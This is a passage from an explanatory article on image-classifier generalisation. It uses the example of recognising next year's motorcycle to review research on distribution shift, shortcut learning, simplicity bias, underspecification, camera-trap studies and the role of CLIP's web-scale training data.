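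| Wildlife cameras, networks already trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues also varied the size of the networks, the length of training and the amount of training data, down to 1 per cent of the full set. These changes only moved a network along the line.

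Recht and colleagues had already sketched a simple model that produces such a line. Give every photograph a difficulty τ and every network a skill s, and let the probability of a correct label be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

acc = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

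On the probit scale, accuracy on any test set is a linear function of s, so plotting the accuracies on two test sets against each other gives a straight line. If the sets differ only in average difficulty, the line has slope 1 and is lower when the set on the vertical axis is harder.

The model is about as pure a version of the hopeful reading as possible, since it gives a network one level of skill at recognising things and treats an unfamiliar motorcycle as just a harder picture. But Recht and colleagues offer it as an illustration of how a line could arise, and warn against taking it for the true explanation. Also, none of the shifts in the table consists of held-out types. In BREEDS, the more accurate networks tended to do better on unseen types, but six networks are too few to establish a line.

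### When ordinary and shifted accuracy come apart

The one-skill model fails if a shift hurts some networks far more than others. Miller and colleagues found such a case in Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images in which networks have to spot tumours in tissue. The shifted test images come from a hospital not in the training data, and hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph slides. Networks that were 95 per cent accurate on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent on the new one.

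Even simple visual noise can weaken the relation. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test pictures, changing each pixel value independently by a random amount drawn from one bell curve, R² was only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures.

Ordinary and shifted accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each many times, varying the random starting point and the length of training. In nearly all the networks, versions that did better on the familiar hospitals tended to do worse on the new one. The differences in ordinary accuracy were small, but the pattern became obvious when the researchers used a training method that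 pushes copies of the last layer to rely on different features. They found similar reversals, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

Teney and colleagues think the big surveys missed this reversal because of how they chose networks. Researchers usually train for a fixed time and keep whichever network scores best on the ordinary test, which discards any that are slightly less accurate on that test but much more accurate on shifted data. When the team plotted only versions trained for the same length of time, and pooled all ten networks, the reversal disappeared from their results too.

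Results can reverse whenever a feature helps on the ordinary test but misleads on the shifted one. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) gives an example with buses and trucks, using networks that locate vehicles as well as label them. Strengthening the link between colour and category in the training data from 0.75 to 0.9 on the paper's scale raised accuracy on trucks by 4.2 per cent on a test with the same bias and lowered it by 21 per cent on a test without it.

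*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation of an extreme case. Colour matched the label in 98 per cent of the training examples and 2 per cent of the shifted examples. A classifier that could use both colour and shape reached about 99 per cent accuracy in training and 14 per cent under the shift. One that used only shape stayed near 85 per cent on both. Choosing between them by accuracy on data like the training set would therefore favour the classifier that did much worse under the shift.

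Even when the training data contain a shortcut, networks with higher ordinary accuracy can also be more accurate under a shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world helped to predict the label. With clean labels, ordinary and shifted accuracy rose together. Higher ordinary accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy when the researchers corrupted each label with a probability of one half and trained until the networks reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. A network can memorise a wrong label only by using details unrelated to the category, and those details may change under the shift. Among networks that had not fully memorised the noisy labels, the two accuracies still rose together, but the relation was weaker.

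In a simplified simulation where half the labels were noisy, larger training sets raised accuracy on ordinary data but lowered it on shifted data. A carefully built dataset would contain far less noise, but label errors are common in datasets gathered automatically from the web, where a seller might list a moped as a motorcycle.

Teney and colleagues propose a rough ordering of these situations by the size of the shift. ImageNet-V2 is at the mild end, where ordinary accuracy is a good guide to accuracy on the new images. As the shift grows, more of the features that worked in training become misleading, and under an extreme shift hardly any network does well. A conventional new motorcycle on an ordinary street seems to belong near the mild end, so a network with better ordinary accuracy will probably also be better at labelling next year's motorcycles. That inference is much less certain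 for an enclosed electric motorcycle, or for images from a city that has just replaced its cameras.

### A car detector made of windows and wheels

Researchers can also examine the network's parameters to see what it computes. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) does this for InceptionV1, an older ImageNet network. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive. A positive weight makes the neuron respond more strongly, and a negative one suppresses it. In this kind of network the weights also depend on position, so a feature can strengthen the neuron's response when it appears at the bottom of a patch of the picture but not at the top.

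In one of the later middle layers, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cars. It combines windows in the upper part of its patch of the image with wheels in the lower part.

This wiring implies a prediction about new cars. A model launched after training still has windows above wheels, and if the earlier neurons respond to its particular windows and wheels, the car neuron should respond too, whatever the badge or the paint. The label would then be correct for a fairly good reason. An upside-down car has the same parts in the wrong places, so the neuron should respond weakly or not at all. The essay reports no such test, and the network might still reach the right label by another route. (How networks handle unusual poses in practice is a later subject.)

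A network can learn more than one arrangement. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right, and later neurons respond to either. A network could perhaps develop a second car detector in the same way if its training data included enough overturned cars.

Windows above wheels is a much better rule than one based on roads, because both parts belong to the car. But it doesn't fully capture the category. A car on its roof is still a car, and a bus also has windows above wheels, so the final label has to depend on other features as well. The next layer spreads the car signal across several neurons that respond mainly to dogs, instead of keeping it in a dedicated car neuron. Olah and colleagues call this "superposition" and suggest that it saves neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

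The evidence for the car neuron is also thinner than for some other neurons. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves, one of which uses a curve detector whose weights they set by hand, but they describe the car neuron only briefly. A motorcycle has no side windows, so recognising one would take a different circuit, which the essay does not trace.

### From simulated streets to real ones

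If a network has learned something general, its internal signal for that thing should still work when the kind of picture changes. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues tested this in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (March 2026). They studied five small vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, including one in two versions. They used a driving simulator to make sets of street scenes that were identical except for one thing, such as a pedestrian in the road. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect that difference from the model's internal numbers.

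The probes covered four concepts:

- whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel is present
- how many there are, from none to four
- position, such as which side of the road a pedestrian is on or which of a truck's indicators is lit
- which way a pedestrian or bicycle is facing

The presence of a pedestrian was easy to read off at short distances, but the direction a pedestrian faced mostly was not. Only the presence and number of pedestrians were then tested on real photographs, all at about five metres. Without training on real scenes, the probes for presence were right in 81.5 to 97.6 per cent of 168 photographs, depending on the model. The probes for number were right in 61.5 to 90.4 per cent, but were tested on only 52 photographs.

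The models therefore seem to represent a nearby pedestrian in much the same way whether the scene is rendered or real. That representation also affects their descriptions. Theodoridis and colleagues could remove the person from a model's description of a simulated scene, while keeping the rest largely accurate, by shifting the model's internal numbers along the direction the probe had found.

It is less clear that the representation is specific to pedestrians. In most of the models, the probes for pedestrians and traffic barrels had found similar directions, so both may partly detect that some object is in the road. A model can also answer incorrectly when a probe can read the relevant information from it. With a truck five metres away, a probe on one model could tell almost perfectly which indicator was lit, but the model's own answers were close to chance.

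None of the probes concerned a vehicle's category, and a pedestrian is hardly a new type of object. A test closer to the case of a new motorcycle would be to train a probe for "motorcycle" on images of existing motorcycles and apply it to ones launched later.

### The same accuracies from different features

Miller and colleagues' survey includes a result that weakens the argument from the line. Some of the classifiers they tested use the nearest-neighbour method, which labels a picture by copying the labels of the most similar training pictures. This method never learns that a car has windows above wheels, yet on several shifts it lies on the same line as the deep networks. A classifier's place on the line therefore cannot show that it has learned the category in any richer sense.

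Suppose that one network recognises motorcycles by their wheels, forks and tank, and another by the road beneath them. If the photographs in both the ordinary and the shifted test show motorcycles on roads, the two networks could get the same score as each other on each test. Improving either network would raise its scores on both tests. Both networks would correctly label next year's model in a photograph taken at the kerb, and their labels would differ only when it was photographed away from a road, such as in a showroom.

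## The case that the network has learned a shallow feature

Ordinary training doesn't favour a network that recognises motorcycles by their wheels, forks and tank over one that uses the road beneath them, because any feature that separates the listed categories can lower the loss. Tarmac is enough to distinguish motorcycles from boats and aeroplanes. It doesn't help distinguish them from cars and bicycles, but a rider in a full-face helmet does, and the texture of chrome or engine fins might too.

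A new motorcycle appears on the same roads as older models, with riders in the same kinds of helmets, and much of its surface is the same kind of metal. A network that relied on any of these shortcuts would still label it correctly, so on this reading the correct label is weak evidence that the network has learned to recognize the category.

Networks can fail when a familiar object appears in unfamiliar surroundings. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that label cows correctly on grass but fail when the cow stands on a beach. A network may also make the opposite error and label a lush hillside with no animals on it "a herd of grazing sheep".

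Geirhos and colleagues also borrow a rule from animal psychology. They tell an anecdote in which experimenters believed that rats could distinguish subtle colours on the walls of a maze, until it turned out that the rats were smelling the paint. Psychologists guard against such mistakes with Morgan's Canon, the rule that one shouldn't credit an animal with a higher faculty when a lower one would explain its behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues apply this rule to neural networks, with shortcuts as the lower faculty. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a network has learned more than a shortcut, but it can't show that a particular network uses one. Showing that requires looking at what training produces.

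### Why training may prefer the simpler feature

Most photographs of motorcycles show both a rider and the machine, so a network could use both. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, show that a network can learn to rely on one feature and ignore another completely, even when the two predict the label equally well. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the categories using that feature alone.

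In their smallest dataset each example is a list of numbers with a label y, which is +1 or −1. The first number, x₁, always equals the label, so one cut at zero separates the two categories. The second number, x₂, is 0 for one label and either +1 or −1 for the other, which takes two cuts. The remaining numbers are noise. A network starts with small random weights, and at that stage the push that training gives to the weight on a number is roughly proportional to the average of the label times that number:

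| Share of examples | y | x₁ | x₂ | y · x₁ | y · x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| One quarter | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| One quarter | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Average | | | | +1 | 0 |

Every example pushes the weight on x₁ in the same direction, while the examples' effects on the weight on x₂ cancel out. Once x₁ alone has brought the loss close to zero, further training does little to make the network use x₂. Shah and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, the weight on x₂ hardly moves from its starting value, and the weight on x₁ ends up larger than the weight on x₂ by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs.

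The researchers then used pictures closer to photographs, each with a handwritten digit stacked on top of a small photograph of a vehicle: a zero above a car, or a one above a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100 per cent accuracy. To find out which half the networks were using, the researchers replaced the digit in each test picture with one drawn at random, regardless of the label, and accuracy fell to chance. When they randomised the vehicles instead, the outputs stayed essentially the same. The vehicles were learnable, since one of the four networks reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had only the vehicles to go on, but the networks trained with digits present would have labelled a truck under a zero as a car.

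A network can learn to rely on a simpler feature even when a more complex one would be more accurate. In another artificial dataset, the simple feature could give at most 95 per cent accuracy, while each of the complex features could give 100. Fully connected networks of six sizes used only the simple feature and reached about 95 per cent.

It is unclear how far this carries over to street photographs. A clean digit on a black background is much easier to read than anything in a street, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that the misleading features in real photographs are the simple ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because the field has no general, rigorous definition of a "feature". Nobody can say how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate motorcycles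 from bicycles by the rider's helmet or by the engine.

### Equal scores from different rules

A network can also learn a shortcut that is no simpler than the sound feature. Suppose helmets and engines predict "motorcycle" equally well in the training photographs and are equally easy to learn. An arbitrary detail of the training run then determines which one the network uses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many networks that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. This is a problem when those networks behave differently on other kinds of data.

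This differs from the colour simulation in the previous section, where the shortcut worked better than the sound feature on data like the training set, so any successful network would have had to use it. With underspecification, a good network is available with no loss of ordinary accuracy, but the training procedure has no way to select it.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other random elements of training. They tested all 50 on damaged versions of the ImageNet test photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

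| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Contrast strongly altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Strong motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Brightness strongly altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' accuracy varied about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a network's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. A more accurate network trained on much more data had the same problem. Thirty versions of it, all starting from the same pre-trained weights, varied by 1.9 points on the contrast test.

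The ObjectNet row is the closest to a new vehicle in a street, though its results are less dramatic. Overall accuracy hardly depended on the seed, but the labels for individual photographs did. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to about half of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with a quarter of the ordinary photographs from the same categories. Part of that increase comes from the larger number of errors, since two networks can be wrong in different ways. Even so, whether a given network correctly labels a single photograph of a new motorcycle may depend partly on the seed.

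D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in networks that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. The performance of ten versions varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. Vehicle classifiers could show the same effect when a city replaces its traffic cameras.

These results are in some tension with those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks all learned the same feature. Perhaps networks consistently learn the same feature when one is clearly the easiest, but the choice depends on chance when several are about equally easy.

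### Animals in unfamiliar places

The best field evidence comes from wildlife camera traps. A camera trap stays in one place and takes a picture whenever something warm or moving passes, so it photographs the same bushes and rocks thousands of times. A fixed traffic camera similarly photographs the same junction over and over.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal such as bobcats and coyotes. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the places and tested it on pictures from other days at those places and from nine new places. All the cameras were in the same region, so the places changed but the kinds of animal did not, which is the reverse of showing a network a new motorcycle in a familiar street.

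| What the network received | Error at familiar places | Error at new places |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only a box around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

With whole pictures, moving to a new place more than doubled the error. That fits a network that had partly learned which animals appear against which backgrounds. Cropping the picture to the animal, as in the second row, removes most of the background. This cut the gap from 22 points to 11, but the error still more than doubled. The crop leaves some background at the edges, and a new place also brings a different camera, angle and light. In one failure, the network labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84. Motor scooters in odd poses cause similar errors.

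Training on more pictures from the same places helped little. When Beery and colleagues increased the training set from a quarter of the available pictures per place to all of them, accuracy on cropped animals at new places rose from 80.6 to 83.4 per cent.

Other researchers have seen similar drops. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites a study of Canadian wildlife photographs in which the best network's accuracy fell from 95.6 per cent at the training locations to 68.7 per cent at unseen ones. Newer systems do better. They usually find the animal first and classify only the crop, starting from a network already trained on a very large image collection. Fergus adapted two such networks to British wildlife, and both got about 90 per cent right on 1,850 photographs from contributors who had no pictures in the training archive. However, *SatoyamaCT* (2026), which presents a set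 of night-time pictures from Japanese farmland, still describes the loss of accuracy at unseen locations as a central challenge.

A classifier can lose accuracy on field pictures because they are hard to read, even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) compared clean photographs with camera-trap pictures and found that accuracy dropped in every model, by 9.6 to 26.6 points. The drops were consistent whether the models had to name a species or a broader group, and the paper concludes that the field pictures were hard to read. This explains Beery and colleagues' result less well, because the cameras at the familiar places also took dark and blurred pictures.

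### The tank classifier that learned the weather

In a famous story about shortcuts, as Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told it in 1992, the army trained an early neural network to spot tanks partly hidden among trees. The network did well, even on pictures held back from training, but it failed completely on new pictures that the researchers took later in the same woods. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

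The tank story illustrates well why a random split proves so little, but it probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects dozens of retellings, finds no original source for any of them. The versions contradict each other on nearly every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the date is anywhere from the 1960s to the Gulf War. In some versions, the network detects the time of day or how the film was developed instead of the tanks. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, noticed that the Dreyfuses' article calls the story a "legend", while a book by Hubert Dreyfus from the same year tells it almost word for word without that qualification.

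In 1962 and 1963 Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and by Kanal's account it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk about such a network half a century earlier and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The essay speculates that the talk was about Kanal's project and that Fredkin's suggestion became a finding as people retold the story. No record shows that anyone tested the suggestion, and the project's preliminary studies already included a plan to remove overall brightness from the pictures.

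Better-documented examples are less clear-cut. The same essay describes an older type of classifier that recognised horses by the copyright watermark on the photographs. A neural network trained for the same task used the horse itself, although it may have relied on the sky to recognise aeroplanes. In another experiment, the accuracy of a car classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57 to 36 per cent when it was tested on cars from a different collection. The classifier had learned peculiarities of its training data as well as something about cars.

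### Armstrong's argument about naive generalisation

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, thinks the problem is how classifiers extend any category. He illustrates it with another stack of digits in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. A picture of a zero above a zero is labeled "zero", and a one above a one is labeled "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower. But every curve of every digit also predicts the label, so hundreds of rules fit the training data. Only pictures in which the features conflict, such as a zero above a one, show which of those rules are worth distinguishing. Armstrong wants a system that detects when this happens and produces several candidate rules, instead of continuing with whichever one it had.

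In 2026 Armstrong widened this into a claim about what current AI lacks. Armstrong says people have "strong generalisation", a mostly unconscious mix of abilities that lets them work in situations they have never met, including the ability to notice that a situation is unfamiliar and pick out the features that matter in it. Standard classifiers, Armstrong argues, don't detect that a situation is unfamiliar. They generalise naively, applying the rule they learned in training to new inputs, and the rule changes only if someone retrains them. Armstrong's example is a classifier that was supposed to separate wolves from huskies but learned to detect snowy backgrounds instead.

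That example is weaker than it looks because, as *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out, the researchers trained the snow detector badly on purpose to see whether people could spot the fault. The broader description is fair for a plain classifier with a fixed list of labels, which has to choose one of them for a jet ski. It matters less for a new motorcycle. If the rule from training is good, extending it naively gives the right answer, and in the interview Armstrong treats a repainted car as a trivial case with only one sensible extension. Next year's commuter bike is close to that case, unlike a machine with two front wheels and a roof.

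In discussing the argument with readers, Armstrong wrote that fully autonomous cars do not exist, mainly because their AI cannot generalise consistently to new situations and so still needs human oversight. Taken literally, this seems to conflict with Waymo's taxis, which in 2026 carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. But Waymo also employs remote staff who can advise a car when it meets a situation it can't resolve, so whether the service is "fully" autonomous depends on how much help is compatible with that term. Armstrong uses "guided generalisation" for systems that rely on this kind of human guidance. A car that requests help has detected that something is out of the ordinary, which is the step at which plain classifiers are supposed to fail. And a request doesn't show that the car misidentified a vehicle, since a blocked lane could also prompt one.

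One reply to Armstrong was that AI systems do generalise worse than people, but critics overestimate the difference. Armstrong accepts that both sides can cite the record as support, either as evidence of skills that keep improving or of failures that engineers patch one at a time with new data. A fairer test for vehicle classifiers would be to leave one without updates for several years and measure its accuracy on each year's new vehicles.

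### What "shallow" should mean

A wheel is a simple feature, round and usually dark, and a network doesn't need many layers to respond to it. It is also part of the motorcycle, and next year's model will still have two wheels. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* mentions a demonstration in which covering the sky in a picture of a tank didn't change a modern network's label, but covering the treads did. Treads are also a simple feature, and few people would object to a network using them to recognize a tank.

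"Shallow" can mean that a feature is easy to compute or that it has nothing to do with membership of the category. Shah and colleagues' experiments are about the first property, although the digit in their stacked pictures had both. The second property causes the harm on new vehicles, so a preference for simple features would do no damage if the simplest way to recognise a motorcycle were by its parts.

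A definition that someone can test should refer to what happens when the picture changes. Call a network's use of "motorcycle" shallow with respect to a particular change if either of these holds:

- people still call the object a motorcycle after the change, but the network stops doing so
- people stop calling it a motorcycle, but the network carries on

Repainting the motorcycle or moving it to a showroom tests for the first failure. Putting a bicycle under the same rider on the same road tests for the second. A network that responded only to wheels would still label the repainted motorcycle correctly, but it would mistake the bicycle for a motorcycle. Wheels are therefore a sound part of a rule but not enough on their own. The definition doesn't settle cases where people disagree, as they might about the machine with two front wheels.

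Shah and colleagues' randomising method turns this into numbers. Take a classifier for motorcycles and bicycles, with equally many of each. Exchange the riders and surroundings between photographs at random, and score the answers against the vehicle. Then put the original riders and surroundings back, exchange the vehicles instead, and score the answers against the label of the original photograph. Two invented networks might come out like this:

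| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95% | 95% |
| Riders and surroundings exchanged | 92% | 56% |
| Vehicles exchanged | 53% | 91% |

Network A follows the vehicle, and Network B follows almost everything except the vehicle.

Features are harder to separate in real photographs than in images of stacked digits. A motorcycle pasted into a photograph may have odd edges or the wrong shadows, which could cause errors by themselves. This is one reason experiments on background and texture need careful controls. The choice of photographs also matters, because a network might rely on the motorcycle when it is clearly visible and on the helmet when the motorcycle is dark or far away. A test with only clear, close pictures would miss that.

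## The case that broad training data makes the new vehicle familiar

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training pictures, would label a new motorcycle correctly if the training data contained something that looked much like it. A larger collection is more likely to contain such a picture, and web-scale models train on hundreds of millions or more pictures from the internet, usually with their captions.

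A collection of that size probably contains dealers' adverts, racing photographs, police bikes, home-built choppers, toy motorcycles, film posters and sketches. Manufacturers often show a concept version of a motorcycle at trade fairs before they launch it, and magazines print artists' guesses at what it will look like. The training data may therefore already include a drawing of the new motorcycle or a photograph of a prototype.

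On this reading, the correct label mainly reflects how much of the range of motorcycles the training data cover. The model may still be using sound features, unlike in the shortcut reading. But its success would be little evidence that it could classify a vehicle unlike any in the training data. Researchers can test this reading by removing the similar pictures from the training data. If the reading is right, accuracy should fall.

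### How CLIP learns from captions

Most of the evidence comes from CLIP models. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained the first ones on 400 million pictures with accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover as many things as possible, they searched the web for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept up to 20,000 pictures for each.

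A CLIP model consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Training takes a batch of pictures with their captions, 32,768 at a time, and adjusts both networks so that each picture's list becomes similar to its own caption's list and dissimilar to the others. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If s_ij is the similarity between picture i and caption j, the probability that the model gives to the correct caption is

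p_i = exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ)

This is softmax again, with captions in place of categories. Training also adjusts the temperature τ, and a smaller τ makes the probabilities more extreme. The loss is the average of two cross-entropies, one for choosing the right caption for each picture and one for choosing the right picture for each caption.

Labelling then needs no further training. The user writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a motorcycle", and the model chooses the text most similar to the picture. If the similarities are 0.30 for motorcycle, 0.20 for bicycle and 0.10 for car, and τ is 0.07, its value at the start of training, the probabilities are about 77, 18 and 4 per cent. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because the model has had no training examples from the task itself, though its training data may include many pictures of motorcycles.

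Used this way, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP models were also much more robust to distribution shift, shrinking the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted datasets by up to 75 per cent.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP with standard ImageNet networks on a wider range of tests. Most of CLIP's gain in robustness came from natural distribution shifts, where the pictures differ without having been deliberately altered. On the other tests, CLIP generally did no better than the standard networks. We would expect this if coverage explained the gain, since the web is full of natural variation.

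### Tracing the robustness to the training pictures

On ImageNet-V2, OpenAI's CLIP models lose about six percentage points of accuracy, half as much as most ImageNet networks. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause of the smaller drop. CLIP was trained on more pictures than earlier networks, and on a different mix of them. It also learned from captions, used a different loss, and took its category names as text.

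To test the effect of the captions, the team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs. They trained some networks on these photographs with the captions and others with ordinary labels. On most shifted tests both groups followed the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models.

They also tried the reverse, using a captioned web collection (YFCC-15M) with nearly all the language removed. A network first learned from the pictures alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture. It then learned ImageNet's categories from the 11 per cent of pictures whose title or description contained exactly one category name. This network scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and an average of 18.8 per cent on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on the full captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 per cent, so the language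 added very little.

The other proposed causes didn't explain the robustness either. Rewording the category texts affected effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would. CLIP-style losses gave little or no effective robustness when the training pictures came from ImageNet. The size of the training set was already an unlikely cause, since smaller training sets had only moved the networks in Miller and colleagues' survey along the line. Fang and colleagues concluded that the cause was the more diverse mix of training pictures.

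This only partly supports the coverage reading. A diverse collection could help because it contains pictures like those in the test, but its variety could also help a model learn which features stay the same when the style or setting changes. Shi and colleagues later showed that most of the measured advantage disappears with a second ordinary test, but CLIP's high accuracy on the shifted tests still needs an explanation.

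### Removing lookalikes and removing a whole style

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed the training pictures that were similar to the test pictures and trained CLIP again. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures, which had about 200 million left after they discarded duplicates. They measured how alike two pictures are by the cosine similarity between the lists of numbers that an existing CLIP model produces for them.

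It was reasonable to suspect that CLIP had trained on pictures similar to the test images. About 3.1 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 0.04 per cent had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly labelled up to 69 per cent of the duplicated sketches, but 35 per cent of those whose closest training picture had a similarity of only 0.38.

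For each test picture t, the researchers found its similarity to the closest picture in ImageNet's training set, here written s*(t). They then deleted every LAION picture x for which

s(t, x) > s*(t)

After this removal, no LAION picture was closer to a test picture than ImageNet's closest one. Every version of the LAION collection also included ImageNet's training set, so the closest match to a test picture was equally close in LAION and ImageNet. ImageNet-R, the other test set that mattered most, contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

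| Pictures deleted from the training data | Number deleted | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Those too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Those too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Those too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% |

CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only a little, to 44.8 per cent, when it was trained without the lookalikes. Based on the usual trend, a network trained only on ImageNet with the same ordinary accuracy would get about 14 per cent right. Near-copies of the test pictures therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. By analogy, a stray picture of a prototype is probably not why a web-scale model recognises the finished motorcycle.

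But the deletions left many sketches in the training data, because a sketch was removed only if it was too close to a test picture. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated that renditions made up at least 6.4 per cent, or around 11 million, of the pictures that survived the broadest deletion. This time the researchers, several of whom had worked on the first study, removed the whole style.

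They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the picture preserved fine texture. They then used these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest, with a threshold strict enough that about 98 per cent of the pictures classified as natural were correct. This produced a set of 57 million natural pictures. They cleaned the test sets in the same way and trained CLIP from scratch on this set and on others of the same size.

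| Training data, 57 million pictures each | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural pictures, 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural pictures, 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as one trained on the random sample, but slightly more accurate on photographs. The relative loss on renditions was about the same with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million. About a million pictures that were not purely natural may still have passed the strict threshold, so 17.8 per cent could be an overestimate.

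The two studies' measurements are compatible, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues present the later result as a direct challenge to the 2023 conclusion. The first study removed the training images closest to each test picture, while the second removed a whole kind of image. To label a sketch, CLIP doesn't need a near-copy of it in the training data, but it does need sketches of some sort.

There is still dispute over how much the model's remaining correct labels after the first kind of deletion show about its robustness to novelty. The 2023 paper suggests that CLIP might recognise a sketch of a dog by combining what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. That would be generalisation, but the model would already be familiar with sketches as a style. A web-scale model could similarly recognise an electric motorcycle by combining what it learned from petrol motorcycles and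 electric cars.

Both studies removed all or some of the pictures in particular styles, but neither removed a type of object. An equivalent test for motorcycles would delete the pictures most similar to each new model in one experiment and every picture of a three-wheeler in another. If types of object follow the same pattern as styles, the first deletion would do little harm and the second considerable harm.

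In the 2024 study, the model trained only on natural pictures had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION when the shifted tests were made up of photographs. That result does apply to a street photograph, and it suggests that sketches and posters of motorcycles, though they may be plentiful on the web, are probably not what makes a new motorcycle recognisable in a photograph.

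### How often a thing appears in the data

If coverage matters, accuracy should also depend on how many training pictures show a thing. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, tested this for 4,029 concepts, mostly category names and other nouns from 27 test collections. They counted a training picture towards a concept only if the concept's name appeared in the caption and an automatic tagger found the concept in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

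For the CLIP models, accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its count n:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

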